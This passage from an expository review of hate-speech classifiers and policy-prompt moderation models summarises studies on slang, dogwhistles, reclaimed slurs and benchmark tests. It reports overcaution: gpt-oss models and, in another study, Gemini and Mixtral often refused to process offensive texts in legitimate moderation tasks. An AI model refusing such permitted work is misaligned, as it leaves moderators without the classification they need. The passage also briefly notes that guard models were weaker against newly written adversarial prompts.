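A more serious problem is that the published correlations do not match the scores in the study's own tables. Ranking the models by those scores gives a correlation of about 0.70 between HateCheck and the Reddit posts, instead of the published −0.27. The other three benchmarks each have a correlation of between 0.66 and 0.75 with the Reddit posts. Four of the five lowest-scoring models on HateCheck are also among the five lowest on the Reddit posts, which would be surprising if the two rankings disagreed.

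Unless Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models in a way they do not describe, their scores suggest that fixed benchmarks are a fairly good guide to which models are better overall. Such a benchmark can still be misleading about a particular model, as the RoBERTa versions show.

### Changes over generations

None of these datasets covers more than about eight years, but some insults take generations to develop. HALTT, the lexicon by Franzese and colleagues, draws on about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 and a similar number of online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. Its 19 words, including "pansy", "swine" and "karen", all had other meanings before they gained hateful ones.

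To find these words, the researchers had two of Google's Gemini 3 models assess 522 candidates, once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one, and looked for words where the answers differed between the two roles. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words, and the two models agreed on about 5%. The researchers therefore combined ten runs of each model, kept the words that appeared in both models' results, and checked those by hand.

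As a check on the method, they chose five words in advance, including "snowflake", and all five survived. The prompt for the historical role gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive, which weakens this evidence.

The HALTT lexicon can't show how quickly a word turns into an insult, because it has no texts from between 1964 and 2001 and its word counts don't separate a word's different senses. It also contains no words that became less offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed insults. They have not yet tested a classifier on HALTT, but they suggest using it to check whether a classifier flags harmless uses, such as "curry" in a recipe.

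Because the old senses survive, a classifier retrained only on the newest abuse could start flagging harmless uses of these words.

### How often does a classifier need retraining?

Nobody has established a general schedule for how quickly classifiers fall behind. Röttger and Pierrehumbert recommend tailoring a deployed hate speech classifier to the current month, even if it does worse on older posts, because moderators mostly care about new ones. But in their own experiment, models trained on labels four to eight months old did about as well as the control. A system like Contro l'odio would be using labels more than two years old, and at that age their models had lost 4% or more. Their figures may not apply to hate speech, where policies change and users try to evade the classifier.

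How quickly a classifier falls behind seems to depend more on events than on how much time has passed. A yearly update could miss most of the abuse about one season of a television show, while the classifier for Chinese posts would have gained little from an update after several years. This is a reason to label a small sample of new content regularly and retrain when the classifier's score on that sample drops.

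Labels are the main cost. Röttger and Pierrehumbert got 20,000 labels a month for free, but people have to read posts to label hate speech, and a random sample contains very little of it. Searching for posts with likely words is quicker, but it finds only posts containing words that somebody already knows to look for.

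## Can a classifier understand words that never appeared in its labelled data?

A classifier that learns about words only from labelled data, like the toy classifier, needs labelled examples of every new word. A pretrained model has also learned from unlabelled text, which may contain thousands of uses of a word that is missing from the labelled data.

### How a label carries over from one word to another

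"Idiot" and "moron" both fit the gap in "he's a complete ___" and in many other sentences, so a model that learns by predicting hidden words gives them similar vectors. Fine-tuning then links the label to the vector instead of the word's spelling. If raters have labelled many posts containing "idiot", the classifier's score for posts containing "moron" rises too.

In a simplified version, each word has a vector of two numbers. Suppose an insult that appears in the labelled posts has the vector (1, 0), and fine-tuning produces a weight of 2.5 for the first number and 0 for the second. The insult adds 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 0 = 2.5 to the sum z. Another insult never appeared in the labelled posts, but pretraining gave it the vector (0.8, 0.6). It adds 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.0, which is 80% as much.

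In the toy classifier, "[group] are [insult]" had a sum of −1 because the insult contributed nothing. With an inherited weight of 2 for the insult, the sum is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, and the score rises from 0.27 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags the sentence, although no rater has labelled the insult. Any inherited weight above 1.0, which is 40% of the known insult's weight, would be enough.

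Words that occur in similar sentences are not always equally offensive, however. A slur and the polite name for the same group both fit "my neighbour is a ___", so their vectors may be similar enough that the classifier wrongly flags the polite name. It can also miss "gammon" used as an insult, because the word's vector is learned mostly from recipes and is not close to that of any insult. Models such as BERT reduce both problems by adjusting each word's vector to the rest of the sentence.

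Researchers have also used shared contexts to search for codewords directly. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes a system that records which words depend on which in sentences from hateful communities. The system then looks for words used like known hate terms but missing from the existing lexicon.

A classifier's output can therefore have some value even if the second step of the sceptical argument is true and past labels do not cover novel language. How well a model can handle a word missing from its labelled data depends on what other sources it has for the word's meaning.

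| Where the meaning can be found | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining text | "Unalive", for a model with recent pretraining but old labels | Fine-tuning or a prompt that draws on what the model has learned |
| In the post itself | An insult coined last week, in "those [insult]s are vermin, throw them out" | A model that can infer meaning from context |
| Nowhere in the post or the pretraining text | A new codeword for a group, in "two [codeword]s moved in next door" | A definition, or other posts that use the word |

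### Words that occur in the pretraining text

Drug slang shows how useful pretraining can be. "Smack" can mean heroin, but it usually means hitting something. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found 5,895 tweets containing the word in a random 1% sample of Twitter from September 2022. A rater judged that only 28 were about opioids, so a word list that flagged every "smack" would have had a precision of about 0.5%.

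GPT-5 flagged 25 of the 28 tweets and five others that the rater had been unsure about. The researchers had not fine-tuned GPT-5 on labelled tweets, but its pretraining text presumably contained both senses of the word many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of the 28 but also flagged 45 others.

Political codewords, or dogwhistles, are harder. They have an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. "Cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most readers but "Jewish" to some antisemites. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3, an early large language model, what the terms meant. They used 12 versions of the prompt, and one of the researchers read all 5,760 answers.

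GPT-3's answers contained the coded meaning 8.5% of the time when the prompt simply asked what the expression meant, and 54.3% of the time when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is and asked what the expression "secretly" means. At least one prompt produced the coded meaning for 80.3% of the dogwhistles, so GPT-3 had evidently learned something about most of them that a plain question did not reveal. But the prompts that worked best included the information that a hidden meaning existed, and a moderator wouldn't know this about an ordinary post.

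GPT-3 also did worse on dogwhistles that began online (29.4% of answers correct) than on those used in formal politics (56.0%). Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised articles that explain particular dogwhistles. If so, it would do worse on codewords that journalists have not yet written about.

Perspective's models derive from BERT, but pretraining did not prevent similar failures. Mendelsohn and colleagues put ordinary group names, slurs and dogwhistles into 237 hateful sentence templates, producing 7,665 sentences. Perspective gave sentences with dogwhistles much lower toxicity scores than those with ordinary group names. Somewhat lower scores are reasonable, since a sentence attacking "cosmopolitans" might not be about Jewish people. But sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary names, perhaps because Perspective did not connect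 some slurs with a group.

Later models do better when they are given a whole sentence. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, gave four models 100 passages from Reddit and the US Congress, half of them containing a dogwhistle. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 and Gemini were each about 87% accurate at detecting whether a passage contained one. A group of 62 online workers was 67% accurate on the same passages.

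A simple word list is a more demanding comparison. Of the 50 passages without a dogwhistle, 25 contained a word from the glossary in its innocent sense. A program that flagged every glossary word would have classified 75 of the 100 passages correctly. The models did better than that, but they often failed to explain the passages they flagged. Gemini, which was best at explaining the dogwhistles, did so with 73.5% accuracy. The workers scored 47.3% on the same task, although they could choose from a list of answers.

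A model may also recognise what a word refers to but miss that someone is using it as an insult. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested three language models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two reviewers had labelled 1,334 of the comments harmful. Muminovic prompted the models to judge whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", without giving definitions or examples.

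| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 for harmful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.808 |

These are good scores for models with no task-specific training, but 26% of the comments were harmful. If GPT-4.1 made errors at the same rates on a site where 1% of comments are harmful, its precision would be about 18%.

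Two annotators read 200 comments on which the models and reviewers disagreed, and found that sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixed languages remained difficult for all three models. Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", for example. Arkham is the asylum in the Batman stories, so the name almost certainly occurs in Claude's pretraining text, but recognising the insult also required inferring that the comment was calling the video's creator insane. Muminovic gives no error rates for the different kinds of comment, so the study does not show how much harder coded insults were than plain ones.

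A word that people used before a model's training cutoff may still be too rare in the pretraining text for the model to learn. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean neologisms and dated each by its earliest known use. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year. A model with a January 2026 cutoff therefore may not know the slang of late 2025.

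### Words that the sentence explains

A person who reads "this food ___ the patient", with an unfamiliar verb in the gap, can guess that the verb means something like "strengthens". *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on this sentence, where the missing word was "revitalizes". An ordinary version of Llama 3 gave the definition "a type of food". A version with extra training in learning new words from examples defined the word as making something more intense or strong, which is close to the dictionary definition.

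Carpenter and colleagues tested the same ability on drug slang. They took 80 tweets that used slang words for opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, then replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon character. The researchers had just invented these meanings, so the models could not have learned them beforehand.

The four models were 90% to 100% accurate on the original tweets, but their average accuracy was 78% after the replacement. Precision was 98% and recall was 59%, so a typical model found about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. Two word lists were tested for comparison. One found 10% of the opioid tweets after the replacement, and the other found none even before the replacement.

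A recall of 59% is more useful for discovering new words than for removing every harmful post. If a model had an independent 59% chance of catching each post containing a new word, it would miss five such posts in a row about 1% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a model that misses one post with a word is probably more likely to miss the next. Still, Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few detected examples can be enough for people to notice a word and search for more examples.

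The experiment's task was easier than moderation. The prompt asked specifically about opioids, so the models only had to decide whether the strange word could mean a drug. Half of the tweets were about opioids, and some of these came from the collection that the researchers had used to choose the prompt.

Kim and colleagues used real new words instead. They asked 21 models to define each word, first on its own and then with one sentence that contained it. Another language model marked the answers, and only a fully correct definition counted. These are results for words that first appeared after each model's training cutoff:

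| Model | Training cutoff | Correct from the word alone | Correct with one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Average of 13 commercial models | | 11.1% | 31.2% |

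A single sentence nearly tripled the average score, but the models still failed to define about two thirds of the words. The scores are not a fair ranking of the models, because each model was tested on a different set of words from after its cutoff. The newest models had few such words, since only 237 in the collection date from 2025 or 2026.

A classifier may not need a full definition, because recognising that a word is an insult is often enough. In an easier test, the models chose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. The commercial models were 83% accurate on words from after their cutoffs, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence of understanding, since a model can often pick the right word without being able to define it.

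Colloquial words were the hardest to define, probably because half of them are blends or abbreviations. "Gapbunssa", for example, means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. A model given only the spelling has few clues to what the word means, as with "seggs". New official terms are often strings of familiar nouns, so the parts suggest the meaning.

These results concern general Korean vocabulary rather than abuse. There seems to be no published test of a 2026 model on hostile words coined after its training cutoff, and the earlier tests with algospeak and neologism pairs do not cover this case.

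### Words that need a definition

Some codewords give a model very few clues to their meaning. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) describes a code in which Twitter users replaced the names of targeted groups with harmless, unrelated words. In pretraining, a model learns the ordinary meaning of such a word, which is the wrong one here. If the rest of the post is mild, as in "two [codeword]s moved in next door", even a better model or a more careful reader can't work out the code from that post alone.

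Other posts may reveal what a new coded word means. Somebody will probably use the word in an openly hostile sentence, or in a place where only the name of the targeted group makes sense. In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) search for codewords in this way. They use known antisemitic expressions to collect posts from platforms that extremists use. They then find the expressions most typical of each post, count how often these occur across the collection, and discard any with an obvious link to Jewish topics. The rest are candidates for coded hatred. Because the method relies on known expressions to find posts, it could miss a group of extremists that has changed its whole vocabulary.

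Once someone has worked out a codeword's meaning, the operator can add the definition to the prompt. Unlike a moderation rule, the definition doesn't specify whether the platform allows the word.

Kruk and colleagues tested whether models could use definitions to identify coded language in 124 passages containing 13 dogwhistles. They gave a model the dogwhistle, its coded meaning and usually ten passages, and asked which passages used the coded meaning. To make the results more reliable, they repeated the question and kept only consistent answers. GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%, but discarding the other answers lowered its recall. Gemini and Mixtral did worse, partly because they sometimes refused to answer questions about offensive language.

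The researchers then used GPT-4 to sort 100,000 passages from Reddit and Congress, and it labelled 16,550 as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with 85.3% of the labels. In some of the passages where they disagreed, the word had a coded meaning that was missing from the glossary. For instance, the glossary defined "terrorist" as a dogwhistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting these labels as correct raised precision to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors were passages that mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a speech in Congress criticising hostility to Muslims.

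These results do not show how much the definitions helped, because GPT-4 may already have learned many of the dogwhistles in pretraining, and the earlier detection test used different passages and a different question. An invented word is a better test because no model can have learned it in pretraining.

*WinoDict* (2022) used invented words in puzzles that ask which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. The prompt defined the invented word, and the model had to use the definition to choose the right answer. The task appeared to be easier when the prompt gave a synonym instead. Most new words have no exact synonym, but a codeword for a group often does, because the group has an ordinary name. An operator could therefore try giving the model that name instead of a definition of the codeword.

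The task appeared harder when the researchers gave a new meaning to a word the models had already learned. They think the familiar word distracted the models. This suggests a definition will help less with "gammon" than with a newly coined insult. The Pokémon names in the opioid test may have caused the same difficulty.

Operators can also collect definitions in bulk. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a program that downloads words marked as derogatory or offensive in an online dictionary, merges the definitions of each word into one list, and uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to discard words that people would not use as hate speech. However, a word reaches such a dictionary only after somebody notices it and writes an entry. Kim and colleagues found that letting models search the web also helped with new words, but did not fully make up for what the models had not learned.

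### Do people understand unfamiliar slang any better?

A model's mistakes on new slang would matter less if a human moderator could correct them. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared people and models on 100 expressions used by children and young teenagers, such as "let him cook" and "skibidi". The participants were 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The study scored each group on how well it understood the expressions' basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context, and whether the expressions could be harmful.

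| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

The moderators knew more of the basic meanings than any model, but three of the four models did better on context, and two did slightly better at recognising possible harm. Adding a moderator who doesn't know the slang would therefore not fix many of the models' mistakes.

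The young people's scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers marked answers against young people's own interpretations. The groups also had different tasks, since the young people saw screenshots and imagined conversations while the models received each expression on its own. A model cannot tell whether "let him cook" is praise or mockery without the conversation, so the test measured the models' knowledge of the expressions, not how well they would classify real messages.

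In a separate breakdown, the models recognised 66% to 76% of direct risks, such as open bullying, 38% to 49% of insults disguised as jokes or harmless questions, and 32% to 42% of expressions that had become harmful over time. Their overall scores for possible harm are almost the same as the lowest of these three results. Either nearly all the harmful expressions belonged to the last type, or the researchers calculated the two sets of scores differently. The models are also old now, and the study does not cover their successors.

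Raters who don't know the slang can make a model look worse than it is. In the opioid study, all four models flagged a tweet that mentioned "actavis", but the rater had labelled it unrelated to opioids. Carpenter and colleagues found that the company Actavis used to make a codeine cough syrup that was popular as a recreational drug. They concluded that the models were probably right, but left the label unchanged.

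In other cases, adults and young people understand the words but disagree about whether they are harmful. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and collected 5,092 messages and posts that these participants considered toxic but adults had judged harmless. On a test set labelled by adults, flagging any of these texts would count as an error. The participants were more tolerant of remarks from family and friends than of remarks from strangers. Giving detection models information such as who had sent a message generally made them more accurate, though it also led some language models to overestimate the risk.

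## Does a written policy solve what labelled examples cannot?

Suppose a platform decides that teenagers, not adults, should determine what counts as harmful among teenagers. A classifier trained on adults' labels would be of little use until somebody relabelled its training data. With a policy prompt, the operator could instead describe the new standard in the written rules that a language model reads with each post.

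### How a policy prompt works

A short policy prompt for the forum that used to ban only slurs might read: "Answer 1 if the post uses a slur against a person or group. Answer 0 if it only quotes or discusses a slur." When the forum decides to ban all personal insults, the operator adds them to the first sentence. The model can then change its answer for "you're an idiot" from 0 to 1.

A fine-tuned classifier can't do this because its answer, f(x), depends only on the post x. A model with a policy prompt computes f(x, p), where p is the policy. In the error bound discussed earlier, two rules that labelled the same text differently made λ large. If the model also receives the policy, the two labels no longer contradict each other.

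A written policy works only if the model applies it correctly. A model that ignored the policy and relied on a general idea of harmful content would still do well on any test whose policy resembled that idea.

### Two systems and their makers' claims

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that interpret a developer's policy when they run. They are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, and anyone may download and modify them. According to OpenAI's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the smaller one has 21 billion.

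Writing the policy takes some skill. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open safety tools organisation ROOST, includes advice on wording and length. Developers can also use a policy somebody else has written. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* reports that the models suit risks that change quickly or have little labelled data, but that they need a lot of computing power and may not always beat trained classifiers.

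CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is much smaller, with 9 billion parameters. It was built by Zentropi, a company co-founded by Dave Willner, formerly of OpenAI. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that traditional classifiers learn what hate speech looked like in their training data, not the policy itself. Changing a policy therefore used to require weeks or months of relabelling. He says CoPE matches GPT-4o's accuracy under any set of criteria and answers in less than 0.2 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

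Willner describes a classifier that detects requests to undress real people in photographs, which Zentropi's system produced in about an hour. He says it catches euphemisms and other subtle requests that he had not listed. But he had tried it on only one set of examples, and he expects somewhat lower accuracy on others. He also acknowledges that the method may not work for highly subjective categories and that its performance in other languages is hard to confirm.

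Both makers have a commercial interest in these claims. Zentropi is building a business on CoPE. OpenAI gives its safeguard models away, but it sells access to other AI models, and developers are more likely to use those if they can control the risks.

Willner also says that even the most advanced general models tend to classify posts according to their own safety training. Zentropi tried to prevent this in CoPE with a technique called Contradictory Example Training. Judging by its name, the technique probably uses examples whose correct label changes with the policy.

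Guard models that learned a fixed set of categories in training have a different weakness, which is that they can be less accurate on new prompts than in published tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that some were far less accurate on newly written prompts than on public benchmark prompts, with a gap of 57 percentage points for one model. This may be because they had been trained on the benchmarks.

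### Do models apply the rule they are given?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the policy by giving it the same text under two different rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) did this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with three rules, which separately prohibited offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. For example, asking how to get away with murder breaks the rule on intent but not the rule on instructions, because the question contains no instructions.

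Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four existing datasets. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate by the original labels, which combine several kinds of harm. When it applied one rule at a time, it was 90% accurate for wording, 69% for intent and 63% for instructions.

They then counted how often a model gave the right answer under both rules of a pair. These are the results for the rules on intent and instructions:

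| Dataset | GPT-5.2, rules agree | GPT-5.2, rules differ | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rules agree | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rules differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 99% | 29% | 99% | 25% |
| X-Sensitive | 98% | 39% | 98% | 34% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 85% | 53% | 91% | 47% |
| ToxicChat | 59% | 17% | 24% | 7% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. A model that ignored the rule would always answer the same way and get none right when the rules differ. GPT-5.2 did much better at separating offensive wording from instructions, getting 58% to 86% of the differing pairs right. Models therefore respond to the rule, but they often mistake a harmful wish for harmful advice.

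In this study, another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For instance, a text broke the rule on intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of the harm, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2 points.

Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority view matched 84% of the labels for intent and 98% for instructions. If the majority was right and the two kinds of error were independent, a perfect model would match only about 82% of the pairs (0.84 × 0.98). The models still score far below that when the rules differ.

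### What happens when the rules change

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested over 20 models on 2,000 texts under the rules of four imaginary platforms. Each platform allowed anything its rules did not explicitly forbid. For example, the shopping site banned all insults in reviews, while the esports chat banned insults about gender but allowed other trash talk.

GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. But precision also falls when fewer texts break the rules, even if a model's error rates stay the same. Judging by the benchmark's counts of each kind of violation, at most a quarter of the texts break the esports rules, while at least 30% break the shopping rules through general insults alone. If the true shares were 20% for esports and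 50% for shopping, a model with the same error rates on both platforms and a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules would have a precision of 0.39 under the esports rules.

The counts also suggest that GPT-4.1 did not ignore the rules. A program that flagged all 1,400 texts containing any kind of violation would have a precision of at most 0.35 under the esports rules. GPT-4.1 had higher precision, although the rules allowed about half the texts it flagged.

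When Dong and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the average F1 of six models rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61. Letting a model reason before answering had mixed results. DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, while that of GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Across the benchmark's two tasks, reasoning also increased DeepSeek's average response time from about 10 seconds to 70.

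Dong and colleagues excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss models because they so often refused to process offensive texts. The smaller model gave no usable answer for 94% of the texts under three of the rule sets and 33% under the fourth. The larger model failed on 38% to 46% of the texts under the first three and 13% under the fourth. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from these models. Fine-tuning for moderation may well have removed the problem, but the benchmark did not include the safeguard versions.

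All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow rules better.

### Written rules and past decisions

Human moderators rarely work from the rules alone, because they also know how colleagues decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how much such decisions add to the written rules. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions like a language model but return a choice or a probability instead of writing text. The models had to choose which rule each post broke or answer that it broke none. In one condition they received only the written rules, and in the other they also received the five most similar posts with the decisions on them.

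| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set with more communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that never flagged anything would score 50%. On the wider Reddit test, Jev scored below 50% with the rules alone. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful context, so the task is difficult for more than just Jev and Laya.

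The past decisions helped Jev in all three tests. On Facebook's policy, Jev scored 52.5% with past decisions and no written policy, even when Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of the rules with arbitrary codes. That condition was somewhat easier, because Jev had to choose only among the rules in the five examples and "no rules broken". Still, the examples evidently contained much of the information Jev needed.

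A platform that moves to policy prompts may still want to keep labelling posts, because it can give the model past decisions, which are labelled data, as examples. It can use a new decision as soon as it adds it to the collection of examples. But when a new codeword first appears, the collection may contain no relevant decision.

Handing decisions to a model could also lead to fewer good decisions. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue this about communities that moderate themselves, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. Volunteers learn about their community by discussing difficult cases, and use what they learn to revise the rules. If a model makes the decisions instead, volunteers may lose that expertise and start writing rules to suit the model rather than the members.

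Neumann and colleagues also point out that a platform's prompt is one of several layers of instructions. The company that developed the model can add instructions with higher priority, so a rule that the platform considers absolute may be overridden. Neumann and colleagues want models only to assist human decisions. Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, and its claim that AI "can only look backward" seems too strong, because models can sometimes infer the meaning of new words from a single sentence.

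### A test with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for a policy prompt because the rule may be easy to state, but the post gives little indication of who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 English-language posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They had to assume the author belonged to that community and judge whether the slur was reclaimed. In about 59% of the posts, a majority judged that it was.

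Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They compared these with four general language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat, and used Perspective as a baseline.

They measured agreement with the community using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

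A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a model and the raters each label 59% of the posts as reclaimed. They would agree on about 52% of posts by chance (0.59² + 0.41²). With a κ of 0.30, they would agree on about 66%.

Across the three slurs, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so no system agreed reliably with the community. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system except Llama 3 (0.04) had a negative κ. With 100 posts per slur, random sampling can move κ by about 0.2 in either direction, so the small negative values are best read as no agreement beyond chance.

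A program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat this, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompts. Perspective was among the weaker systems. Moderation systems and general models did not differ consistently.

WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so this is better evidence against using it on social media posts than against the model itself. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, even though its written policy allows them. The policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly use within the group does not do.

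### What the added definitions changed

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems by adding instructions. For the general models and Omni-Moderation, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and derogatory use as disparaging. They also added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation.

The additions brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma closer to the community's labels. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse, because more of their changed answers were wrong than right.

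ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a program that called everything reclaimed would score 0.74. The new sentence mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient toward both kinds of post. On average, it lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the reduction was larger for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). An operator who added this sentence would wrongly flag fewer reclaimed posts but also miss more abuse.

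The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words such as "pride" and "camaraderie" became prominent in the explanations, whichever label the model chose. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. Without the definitions, the explanations referred more to details of the post, such as emoji and hashtags. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. But a person given definitions would probably repeat them too, and Chance and Chang acknowledge that word counts can't show how deeply a model reasons.

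The longer prompt for the general models also included the assumption that the author belonged to the group. The raters had worked under that assumption throughout, but the shorter prompt omitted it. Some of the low agreement with the shorter prompt may therefore come from this omission, and some of the improvement with the longer one may come from the added assumption instead of the definitions.

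Chance and Chang found that only systems with their policy in the prompt could be steered, and they count LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard among those that could not. Their classification of LlamaGuard 3 is less certain, because Neumann and colleagues describe Llama Guard as taking its list of categories as an input. An operator may be able to edit that list, and Chance and Chang report results for only one version of it.

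### New rules, new meanings and missing context

A policy prompt helps most when the rule has changed but the language has not. A forum that newly bans personal insults can start enforcing the ban the same afternoon, without relabelling thousands of old posts. It would still need to check the results, since a model may handle one distinction well and another badly.

A written policy does not by itself help a model recognise a word's new meaning. A platform that had always banned insults would not have needed to change its policy when "gammon" became one, but a model trained only on the word's older sense would have applied that policy wrongly. The operator could add a definition only after somebody had noticed the new use.

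Better policy wording can't supply missing context either. "Members of a group may use reclaimed slurs among themselves" is a clear rule, and a moderator who knew the people involved could often apply it. A model that receives only the post can't reliably infer who wrote it and for whom. It would need the surrounding conversation or some information about the author, which may not be available for a short post from a new account.

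## What do targeted tests reveal that an ordinary test score hides?

Developers usually judge a classifier by its score on a held-out test set, whether it works from labels or a written policy. Surface cues can inflate that score. Suppose 95% of the posts containing "hate [group]" in a collection are hateful, and the other 5% are sentences like "I don't hate [group]". A classifier that flags every post with those words is right about 95% of them in both the training and test sets, so learning what "don't" means would raise its accuracy on these posts by about five points at most.

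A functional test removes this reward by choosing the cases differently. In software engineering, a functional test gives a program chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, without looking at the code. For a content classifier, each test is a set of short texts that check one ability, such as handling negation. The researchers pair hateful sentences with nearly identical ones that need the opposite label. The toy classifier gives "I hate [group]" and "I don't hate [group]" the same score, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on a test made of such pairs would be 50%, however well the word "hate" predicted the label in the original collection.

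### Building HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to hate speech in *HateCheck*, a suite of 29 tests in English. They began with 59 abilities they might test, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations. Most of the organisations monitor and report online hate, and most of the interviewees had experienced it themselves. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to object to it, so the researchers included a test for this.

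They cut the list to 29 using two practical criteria. Each case had to be a single text that makes sense without a picture or a conversation. Its label also had to be clear, which ruled out humour, because the interviewees and the literature do not agree on when a joke is hateful.

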